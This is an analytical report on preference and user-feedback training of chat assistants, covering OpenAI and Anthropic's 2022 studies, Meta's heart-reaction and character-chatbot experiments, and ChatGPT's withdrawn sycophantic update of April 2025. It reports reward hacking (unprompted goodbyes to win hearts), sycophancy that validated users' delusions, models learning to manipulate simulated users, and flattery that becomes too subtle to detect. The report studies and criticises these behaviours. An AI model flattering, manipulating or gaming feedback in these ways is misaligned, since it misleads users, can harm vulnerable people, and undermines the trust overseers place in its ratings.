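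The win rates did not come from exactly the models that customers received, either. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI said that the deployed versions used the same feedback data but a "slightly different training method". OpenAI later listed its models' training methods. According to a summary of that list in a comment on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI made text-davinci-002, one of the successors, by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7, and only text-davinci-003 used RLHF. Another post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of deceiving readers, while a reply to it argues that OpenAI never explicitly lied but made the mistake easy to make. The reply's reading fits the footnote better, though "slightly different" was a poor description if the change was to drop reinforcement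 learning.

### Anthropic's study of the same year

In April 2022 Anthropic published a similar experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), with raters who were closer to being users. The raters held conversations with a model on subjects they chose and picked the better of two replies at each turn. They therefore judged answers to their own messages, although they were paid to think of something to ask.

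Bai and colleagues mostly left raters to decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, and selected them for the quality of their writing and conversation. Raters and researchers agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, a rate the researchers call poor. OpenAI's figure of 73 per cent measures agreement among raters, so the two are not directly comparable. However, OpenAI had also chosen its raters partly for agreeing with its researchers and given them detailed instructions. High agreement can show that a company has trained its raters consistently, but not that users would judge the same way.

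Like Ouyang and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers found that people preferred the tuned models and that TruthfulQA scores improved. Tuning raised their larger models' scores on most standard benchmarks but lowered those of the smaller models. They collected separate data on harmlessness by asking raters to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful of two. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and the reverse was also true. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to their data, which showed the model what to avoid but never what a good reply to a difficult request looks like. Training on more of the helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

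Bai and colleagues also tested whether answers improve as the reward model's scores rise. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train the assistant and the other to check it. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. Raters' preferences also did not match the reward model's predictions. In response, the researchers collected new comparisons on the latest models and retrained roughly every week. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, raters preferred the assistant trained on the mixture that included the new comparisons.

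Collecting new comparisons could not correct errors that raters didn't notice. Anthropic told its raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and the raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Bai and colleagues concluded that raters stop penalising errors once the errors become subtle enough, and expected other methods to work better for honesty.

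### What has changed since 2022

Human comparisons now make up a smaller part of training than they did for InstructGPT. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human judgements for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. Developers have since added rewards for answers that can be checked, so a current assistant's success is weaker evidence that human feedback works than InstructGPT's was.

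Some judgements now come from users, who don't have to guess what a request meant. But OpenAI had told its raters to put truth and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, and users clicking thumbs-up get no such instructions. OpenAI's metrics did not make up for the missing instructions in April 2025. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that they looked good for a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew within days for extreme sycophancy.

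The comparison models have also changed. InstructGPT could beat GPT-3 just by attempting the task. When both assistants are already tuned, both will usually attempt the request, so a rater's choice is more likely to depend on tone, length or an error that is hard to spot. A win rate of 55 per cent between two tuned assistants, compared with the 85 per cent of 2022, therefore doesn't show that human feedback has become less effective.

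## Meta's live experiments with user reactions and engagement

OpenAI's 2022 study left open whether users shared its raters' preferences. Two papers from Meta bear on that question more directly, because the company put tuned models into its own products and recorded what users did. The first is about the heart reactions people leave on messages from Meta AI, a general-purpose assistant. The second is about chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta assessed these chatbots by how often people came back and how much they used them.

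Chai Research, a smaller company that runs an app for social chatbots, had already tried something similar. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour, then used it to discard low-scoring replies before users saw them. In live A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70 per cent, and the company reports that retention, the share of users who keep coming back, rose by more than 30 per cent. Long conversations are a reasonable aim for a companion app, but less so for an assistant that people open to get something done.

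### Turning hearts into a reward

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to leave a heart on it. Han and colleagues considered hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down as possible rewards, and checked how each related to retention. They counted a new user as retained if the person was active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After adjusting for how heavily people used the assistant on their first day, they found that a rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of retention. The figure for thumbs-up was 5 per cent, and more thumbs-down was associated with lower odds. The researchers chose hearts partly because of this link with retention and partly because a heart is hard to misread.

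They then trained a small Llama model to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They used a million messages, each with the conversation leading up to it. Because so few messages get a heart, the researchers included extra hearted ones until these made up a tenth of the data. Given a random hearted message and a random unhearted one, the model scores the hearted one higher about 85 per cent of the time.

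The researchers knew about two weaknesses in the predictor before they used it. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so they expected it to improve only tone or style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Filtering the data barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

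A heart also rates a single message, whereas a rater usually compares two answers to the same prompt. To test whether this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of Anthropic's comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers ranked pairs only 3 per cent less accurately than one trained on the full comparisons, which suggests that the format of the data matters little. But the labels still came from raters who had compared two answers, so the test could not reproduce users' habits about when to leave a heart.

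The predictor forecast heart reactions well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions in Meta's live tests. They suggest using the predictor to screen updates before release, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They warn that using it alone would give too much weight to a positive tone.

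### The live test

The three versions in the main experiment started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Their training gave predicted hearts weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Han and colleagues randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
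| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7 per cent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 per cent at 0.3. The larger increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The other messages got no heart, which doesn't show whether those users were satisfied, indifferent or annoyed.

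Han and colleagues calculate that the true increase lies between about 187 and 374 hearts per million at a weight of 0.3, and between 7 and 187 at 0.1. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they treated every prompt as an independent trial even though they had randomised by user. In the terms of *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018), the randomisation unit was the user but the analysis unit was the prompt. Some people leave hearts often and others never do, so ten prompts from one person provide less information than one prompt from each of ten people.

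Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, show how much this can matter. Working at Facebook, they compared groups of search users who had all received the same treatment, so any difference was due to chance. With two weeks of data, a test that treated every observation as independent could find a "significant" difference nearly half the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent. If one ignores differences between prompts, their formula for the variance implies that

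$$\frac{\text{true variance}}{\text{variance assuming independence}} = 1 + (\nu - 1)\rho$$

Here ρ is the correlation between two messages from the same user, and ν is the number of messages sent by a message's user, averaged over all messages. Heavy users make ν large. If nine people send one message each and a tenth sends 91, the average is 10 messages per person, but ν is about 83.

The 9.7 per cent increase at a weight of 0.1 could be chance. Its range would include zero if the variance were 17 per cent larger than the researchers assumed, and with ν at 20 a correlation of only 0.01 would be enough. The increase does fall between the results for the other two versions, as a true effect would. The 28 per cent increase at a weight of 0.3 is probably real, because its range would include zero only if the variance were about nine times larger, which at the same ν means a correlation of 0.42.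 Its size is still less certain than the published range suggests.

Helpfulness, by contrast, fell. The researchers report that the average score from the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons dropped by 4 per cent at the lower weight and 16 per cent at the higher. Only differences between rewards matter, so the gap in scores is more informative than the percentage. At the lower weight the gap is 0.07, a small loss: the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that annotators would prefer the version without the heart reward about 52 per cent of the time. At the higher weight the loss is noticeable, with a gap of 0.25 and a predicted preference of about 56 per cent.

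Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the training earned up to 28 per cent more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Their results don't support this, because the version that earned 28 per cent more hearts also lost the most helpfulness, and both versions trained for hearts had slightly more safety violations. Elsewhere they call some trade-off unavoidable and attribute it to the smaller share of training left for helpfulness, though their three versions can't confirm this.

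### Goodbyes and good cheer

The word "bye" appeared in 0.72 per cent of answers from the version with no heart reward, 2.0 per cent when the reward had a weight of 0.1 and 2.8 per cent at 0.3. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, perhaps to thank the assistant for the whole exchange, but the heart is recorded on the last message. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The predictor therefore gave farewells high scores, and training made them more common whether or not the conversation was over.

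In one example, a user says hello and the assistant replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times and gets a goodbye each time. Han and colleagues found this repetition only in the version with a weight of 0.3, and they treat it as reward hacking. Both versions trained for hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often. Few users will miss "How can I help you further?", but sometimes the assistant can only find out what the user meant by asking.

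The goodbyes probably account for little of the rise in hearts. With the heart reward weighted at 0.3, about 20,800 more messages per million contained "bye" than without it. If those messages received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would add only about 21 of the 280 additional hearts.

Tone is a more likely source. Han and colleagues found that the tuned versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and an automatic sentiment classifier rated them more positive. Answer length changed by no more than 2 per cent, which rules out padding as the cause. Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

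The measure itself may have contributed to the increase. Han and colleagues report hearts per message, which can rise if people leave the same number of hearts but exchange fewer messages. Suppose conversations average ten messages and one in a hundred ends with a heart. If the assistant closes conversations after eight messages instead, hearts per message rise by 25 per cent although users are no happier. An assistant that says goodbye early and asks fewer questions might well shorten conversations. Comparing hearts per user would show whether this happened.

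The researchers propose rewarding predicted heart reactions only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye would then be rewarded when the user was plainly leaving, but not in reply to a greeting. They left this for later work and instead limited reward hacking by giving predicted hearts a lower weight.

### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a product with a different purpose, which lets people on Meta's platforms create a character with a name, traits and instructions, then chat with it or share it with others. The researchers built fifteen versions of the underlying model. They tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

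Their main reward came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies but often disagreed. In one experiment, a reward model's accuracy at predicting a single annotator's choice stayed near 60 per cent with further training, while its accuracy on pairs where three annotators all agreed rose from 67 to 71 per cent. The researchers conclude that a model can learn a shared pattern from inconsistent judgements, but that testing whether it has done so requires pairs on which people agree.

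Each release went through a seven-day A/B test with randomly assigned users. Nie and colleagues measured two outcomes:

- Engagement breadth is the share of days in the week on which a user engaged with the product, averaged over all users in the group.
- Engagement depth is the total amount of engagement, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who engaged at all.

Depth can mislead if a new version changes who remains active. Suppose that in a group of 100 active users, half send 20 messages a week and half send 4, for a depth of 12. A new version causes 25 of the lighter users to leave and changes nothing for anyone else. Depth then rises 22 per cent, to 14.7, even though the group sends fewer messages in total. Breadth would fall, so reporting both measures helps guard against this.

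The table shows the change in each measure relative to the version then in use, with approximate 95 per cent margins. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's answer higher than the old version's, on prompts from Meta's internal testers and from users.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, internal | Reward-model win rate, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
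| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.1% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 50.3% | 55.7% |

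Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight releases improved engagement. That is true of breadth and depth separately, but only six releases improved both, because version 8 did not improve breadth and version 12 did not improve depth. Four of those six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both by more than the margin of error. These margins are more trustworthy than those in the heart study because the researchers added up each person's activity before comparing groups.

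### The failure of version 12

Before its release in November 2024, version 12 received a higher score than version 11 from the reward model in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on user prompts, the best result of any update so far. Successful releases had usually scored between 50 and 65 per cent. On internal prompts, however, version 12 won only 43.7 per cent of comparisons, which suggested that it was worse than version 11.

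The live test results were consistent with those from the internal prompts. Breadth hardly changed, and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues conclude that the training had overfitted, pushing the model towards answers unlike those the annotators had judged, where the reward model's scores were unreliable. They also blame heavy use of emojis, but their table gives little support for that, since emojis appeared in 16.7 per cent of version 12's answers, compared with 15.9 per cent for version 11 and 20.2 per cent for version 10.

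After this failure the researchers decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65 per cent, and ideally near 60, and to treat a large gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. They write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1 per cent on user prompts, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any release. Version 11 had also exceeded 65 per cent and done well. The gap looks like the better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and 11 for version 14, but a single failure isn't enough to establish a rule.

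### Why the second team avoided training directly on reactions

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They used only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions, and only to help choose examples for supervised training. They give four reasons for not using such predictors as rewards in reinforcement learning.

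Users often give feedback late. When an assistant asks a clarifying question and then gives a good answer, they tend to click on the answer rather than the question. A model trained on those clicks will favour long answers over asking what the user meant. This fits the loss of follow-up questions in the heart experiment.

Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common. Nie and colleagues say this reproduces the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT, where OpenAI had also used thumbs-up as a reward. Meta AI's goodbyes probably have the same cause.

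The third problem is that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varies by activity, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore do well by recognising the activity without judging the answer. This may partly explain the high accuracy of the heart predictor, since hearts cluster in a few kinds of conversation. Recognising the activity does not help the predictor choose between answers to the same prompt, because the activity is mostly the same for all of them. However, the predictor could still reward an assistant for steering the conversation towards romance.

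Finally, the predictors gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. If someone was already delighted, even a poor reply got a high score.

Training directly on user feedback may also cause harms that these engagement tests wouldn't detect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports experiments in which models learned to manipulate simulated users into giving positive feedback, while the reward kept rising. The manipulative models often scored little worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that such manipulation can happen but not how often it happens in a product.

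The Meta papers are compatible on this point. Han and colleagues showed that training directly on hearts can produce more hearts. Nie and colleagues doubt that a product should rely on such training, and they call the use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

### Instructions and general ability

The character chatbots became much better at following their instructions. In mildly adversarial test conversations, the share of answers that violated a character's description fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8, as judged by a language model. On a broader set of prompts, the researchers report a smaller fall, from about 27 to 16 per cent by version 15. This clearly helps users get the character they asked for, such as a detective who stays gloomy.

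Nie and colleagues take it as evidence that engagement and instruction-following need not conflict. It doesn't show that training for engagement improved instruction-following, though, because Meta had also collected data specifically to improve instruction-following. In a separate exercise, annotators challenged the model to stay in character, marked the replies that broke the instructions, and wrote a better reply when both options had failed.

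General ability declined at first. The table compares versions 7 and 14 with the baseline, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Test | Llama 3 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: general knowledge | 83.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |
| IFEval: checkable instructions | 87.5 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| MATH: harder mathematics | 68.0 | 50.5 | 58.7 |
| GPQA: graduate-level science | 46.7 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
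| HumanEval: programming | 80.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| MBPP: programming | 86.0 | 66.6 | 55.8 |

Later versions recovered on general knowledge and partly on mathematics, but one of the two programming scores kept falling. People rarely ask fictional characters to write code, so these losses may matter little in this product. In a general assistant, they would outweigh the gains from the same training. One of the paper's headline results is a rise in instruction-following from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent. This is the improvement from version 2 to version 7, and the IFEval row shows that even version 7 scored slightly below the baseline.

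Before the launch, paid annotators compared the chatbots with OpenAI's GPT-4o and preferred GPT-4o more often than not. The chatbots' win rate rose from 38.5 per cent for version 2 to 46.2 per cent for version 7. Meta launched anyway because the chatbots had improved steadily and small live tests had given encouraging results.

### What caused the gains

The heart study tests the effect of adding predicted hearts to the reward, not the effect of human feedback as a whole. Even the version with no heart reward had learned from annotators' comparisons, both in Meta's earlier tuning and in this experiment.

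The character study mostly compares whole releases, each of which could include new training data, new methods, fixes for particular faults and new features. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and in an A/B test this raised breadth by 1.7 per cent over text-only versions, as much as version 9's entire gain. In version 10 the chatbot began to send pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of that release's gain. At least two of the increases in breadth are therefore better evidence of the effect of pictures than of preference fine-tuning.

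Some of Meta's smaller tests isolate a training choice. One started from the same model and compared reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's conversations with the same training on older prompts. The recent prompts produced 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth. In another test, a method that learns from the scores of every candidate answer produced 1.5 per cent more breadth than one that learns from pairs. None of the tests removed the annotators' preferences entirely, so we can't tell from them how much those preferences contributed.

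Nie and colleagues also plot cumulative growth in engagement after the launch, but caution that model updates were not its only cause. A seven-day test can't show that a gain lasted, so adding up the gains from eight such tests would not give the improvement over the whole period.

### Did users get what they expected?

Meta has a reasonable case for not relying on annotators alone. A user who leaves a heart took part in the conversation and knows whether it comforted or amused them. A chat with a fictional detective has no correct answers to grade it against, so the behaviour of the people who chose to have it is relevant evidence. Han and colleagues are also careful to call hearts a practical proxy and say they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction directly.

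Hearts are evidence that users liked a response immediately, which is one of the four senses of meeting expectations. They are better evidence for users who want company than for users who want facts. If Meta's argument about annotators is right, the lower helpfulness score may only mean that the model moved from the annotators' taste towards the users'. But the predictor can't reliably distinguish true answers from false ones, so its scores give no reason to think that users would still approve after checking. For example, a user might leave a heart on a cheerful assessment of a meal-delivery plan without noticing that the plan loses £20 on each customer.

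The link between hearts and retention doesn't fill this gap. It need not be causal, because people who already like the assistant will tend both to leave hearts and to return. The retention analysis also concerns a 10-percentage-point difference in the heart rate, while the most successful version raised that rate by 0.028 points. Even if the link were entirely causal and held for such small changes, the odds of retention would rise by only about 0.02 per cent. Han and colleagues report hearts as the outcome of the live test and leave retention as a target for future work. They also suspect that the goodbyes could harm engagement in the long run.

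Engagement has a different weakness. People can use a product more because it serves them badly. Someone who needs four attempts to get a recipe converted to metric units sends four times as many messages as someone who needs one, and this would register as an improvement in depth. The problem is smaller for character chatbots, where the conversation is often the point. A person who enjoys a role-play and comes back on five days instead of four has probably got at least part of what they wanted. But Nie and colleagues say the product is also meant to support social connection and wellbeing, which neither breadth nor depth measures.

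People can also want to keep talking to an assistant without finding it more useful. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 54.6 per cent of 500 participants chose to continue with a sycophantic assistant rather than a neutral or a challenging one. Those who did were no more likely than the other participants to say that the assistant they chose gave the most useful advice.

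A week may be too short to see such appeal wear off. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a month-long trial in which about 2,000 British adults used versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the model from which Meta built its characters. In the first session, users rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Sessions took place on weekdays, so a one-week test would have caught only about a fifth of that decline. Over the month, users rated the warmer versions no more helpful than the distant ones.

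People can also like an AI less and still return to it. In that trial, 23 per cent of participants grew sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warmer version of the AI instead of a distant one. If such a person kept coming back, Meta's measures would count the visits as engagement.

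## ChatGPT after April 2025: a withdrawn update, a cooler successor and selectable personalities

Meta trained the same model with and without a reward for hearts, so it could measure the reward's effect. OpenAI has published no such comparison for the best-known failure linked to user feedback, a ChatGPT update from April 2025. It released the update on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The main public sources are two OpenAI posts and a New York Times investigation, for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts largely agree on what happened, but the newspaper is more definite about the cause.

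### An update that did well in testing

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had been adjusting the model's personality for a year. In its *Model Release Notes* for August 2024, the company announced a version that users tended to prefer and said it was still working out how to measure and explain such changes in detail.

For the April update, engineers built many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI then A/B tested these. Four employees told the reporters that one version, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. OpenAI adds that its offline evaluations, which score a model's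 answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good too. Its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but none of the evaluations it required before a release measured it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI also had staff talk to the model at length, a step it calls a "vibe check". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish with praise. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's account is milder: some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company launched the model despite testers' doubts because users in the A/B test had liked it.

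OpenAI said publicly that the update improved memory and problem-solving in science and mathematics, with "subtle changes" to make the model more proactive. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

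That previous version, called GG, dated from late March. It was less flattering than HH, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### How much the thumbs reward contributed

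The update combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the training data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a data source OpenAI had already used to train its models.

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

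Changes can pass tests separately but fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and three changes raise the flattering answer's reward by 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1. The candid answer still leads by at least 0.2 with any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.05 with all three. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and the optimisation strength is β = 10, the flattering answer appears 12 per cent of the time with the largest change alone and 62 per cent with all three.

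Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the cause more firmly, writing that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the reporters don't describe the analysis behind this finding, and OpenAI has not published results from a run of HH without the added reward.

The thumbs reward may not be solely to blame, since GG was already too sycophantic before the April update introduced that reward. The added reward could have made an existing problem worse, as OpenAI's wording also suggests. Data from Nie and colleagues at Meta give independent grounds for suspicion, because users' reactions clustered around thanks and compliments.

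Users' approval also mattered after training. OpenAI picked HH from several candidates partly because test users liked it best. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. If flattery raises approval, choosing the most popular candidate will tend to select a flattering one, even if nobody trained it on thumbs ratings. Thumbs ratings were also among the results OpenAI looked at in A/B tests, which made the test a poor check on the new reward, because a model trained to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them.

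### Why test users liked what others rejected

Most users may not have turned against HH. An A/B test averages over everyone in it, while public complaints come from people annoyed enough to write them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the critics as OpenAI's most vocal users. Even 5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been 25 million people. OpenAI says it monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, but it hasn't published how ratings or return visits changed after the release.

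Timing may explain part of the difference. A thumbs-up rates one answer, but compliments that are pleasant at first can become tiresome when repeated. OpenAI gave a version of this explanation in its first post, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves.

People in the A/B test also judged their own conversations, probably without seeing anyone else's. After the release, users posted examples and compared them. Someone who had enjoyed hearing that their business plan was brilliant had less reason to enjoy it after learning how readily the model gave praise, even to the soggy cereal cafe. This explanation fits the speed of the reaction, though nobody has tested it.

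The higher return rate doesn't settle whether HH was better for people. Users may have come back for the improved memory or because the model kept prompting them to continue. OpenAI also had some evidence that heavy use might not mean users were benefiting. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to it more.

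Average ratings are especially bad at detecting rare harm. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 35 people in an A/B test of 50,000. If the new version made all 35 worse, the average rating would hardly move. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, which lasted only days, but they show why a company can't rely on average ratings when hundreds of millions of people use one model.

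OpenAI promised that it would be prepared to block a launch over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. This shows that OpenAI was willing to reverse a release quickly, although it was responding to content flags rather than flattery.

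### Whether later versions flattered less

OpenAI's own figures show much less sycophancy in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives sycophancy scores, where lower is better, for answers to a fixed set of messages resembling real use. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. OpenAI also sampled real answers in early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paid users.

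These scores should be read with some caution because OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. The model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the scoring detected. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the worry that such training will eventually teach models to flatter people too subtly for them to notice, though it also calls the shift to subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term.

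*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an independent audit, found the same direction of change, with GPT-4o scoring about three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviours in the ChatGPT app. The audit used 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudo-scientific theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a user through 20 turns of conversation. Research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded each reply for behaviours such as praise, escalation and pushback, rating the strength of each from 1 to 3.

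GPT-5 still averaged nearly one point of sycophancy per turn, where a strong instance could count for up to three points, and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. The audit covered only 14 conversations for each model in the app, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the individual behaviours. However, the main results were the same whichever grader's scores the researchers used. The audit took place months after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, so it did not measure how bad that update was.

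Kirgis and colleagues also ran the conversations through OpenAI's API, where GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviours as it had in the app. One possible reason is that the app was not always using GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in late September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. If that happened in the audit, some answers recorded as GPT-4o's came from a newer model, and the real gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is larger than the one measured in the app.

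GPT-5's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. In August, the researchers found roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours as protective ones across 14 openings. When they tested the same openings through the API in October, protective behaviours predominated by a similar factor. OpenAI had updated the model on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) credits this update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, with reducing unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. The update may explain the reversal, but the audit can't confirm it.

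The most recent broad comparison, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), is less encouraging. It tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the GPT-5.6 models behind ChatGPT in September 2026, on 60 opening messages written for the study, in which a user faces a practical decision and leans one way. Another language model counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning. Every model gave more arguments for it than against it. Since 2024 the average share of supporting arguments has changed by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. Separate measures of flattery and agreement show no significant trend either.

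This is compatible with the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues followed long conversations with a troubled user, and OpenAI compared two of its own models. Conlon and Schwardmann looked at first replies about ordinary decisions, across the industry. A developer can stop its assistant from endorsing a delusion even if the assistant still tends to support whatever job or investment a user already favours.

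Companies' published scores can't be compared to find which assistant flatters least. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that on an automated audit scored from 1 to 10, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. Anthropic counts excessive apology as sycophancy, and its audit used different conversations from OpenAI's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on an evaluation of emotional reliance among users under 18. That evaluation uses difficult cases chosen from real conversations, with protections for teenagers switched on, so it doesn't measure how often the model flatters adults.

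### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users disliked GPT-5 because it was less validating. They called it cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI had made the change harder to accept by removing GPT-4o for most users on the day GPT-5 launched. During the launch demonstration, it had also asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o.

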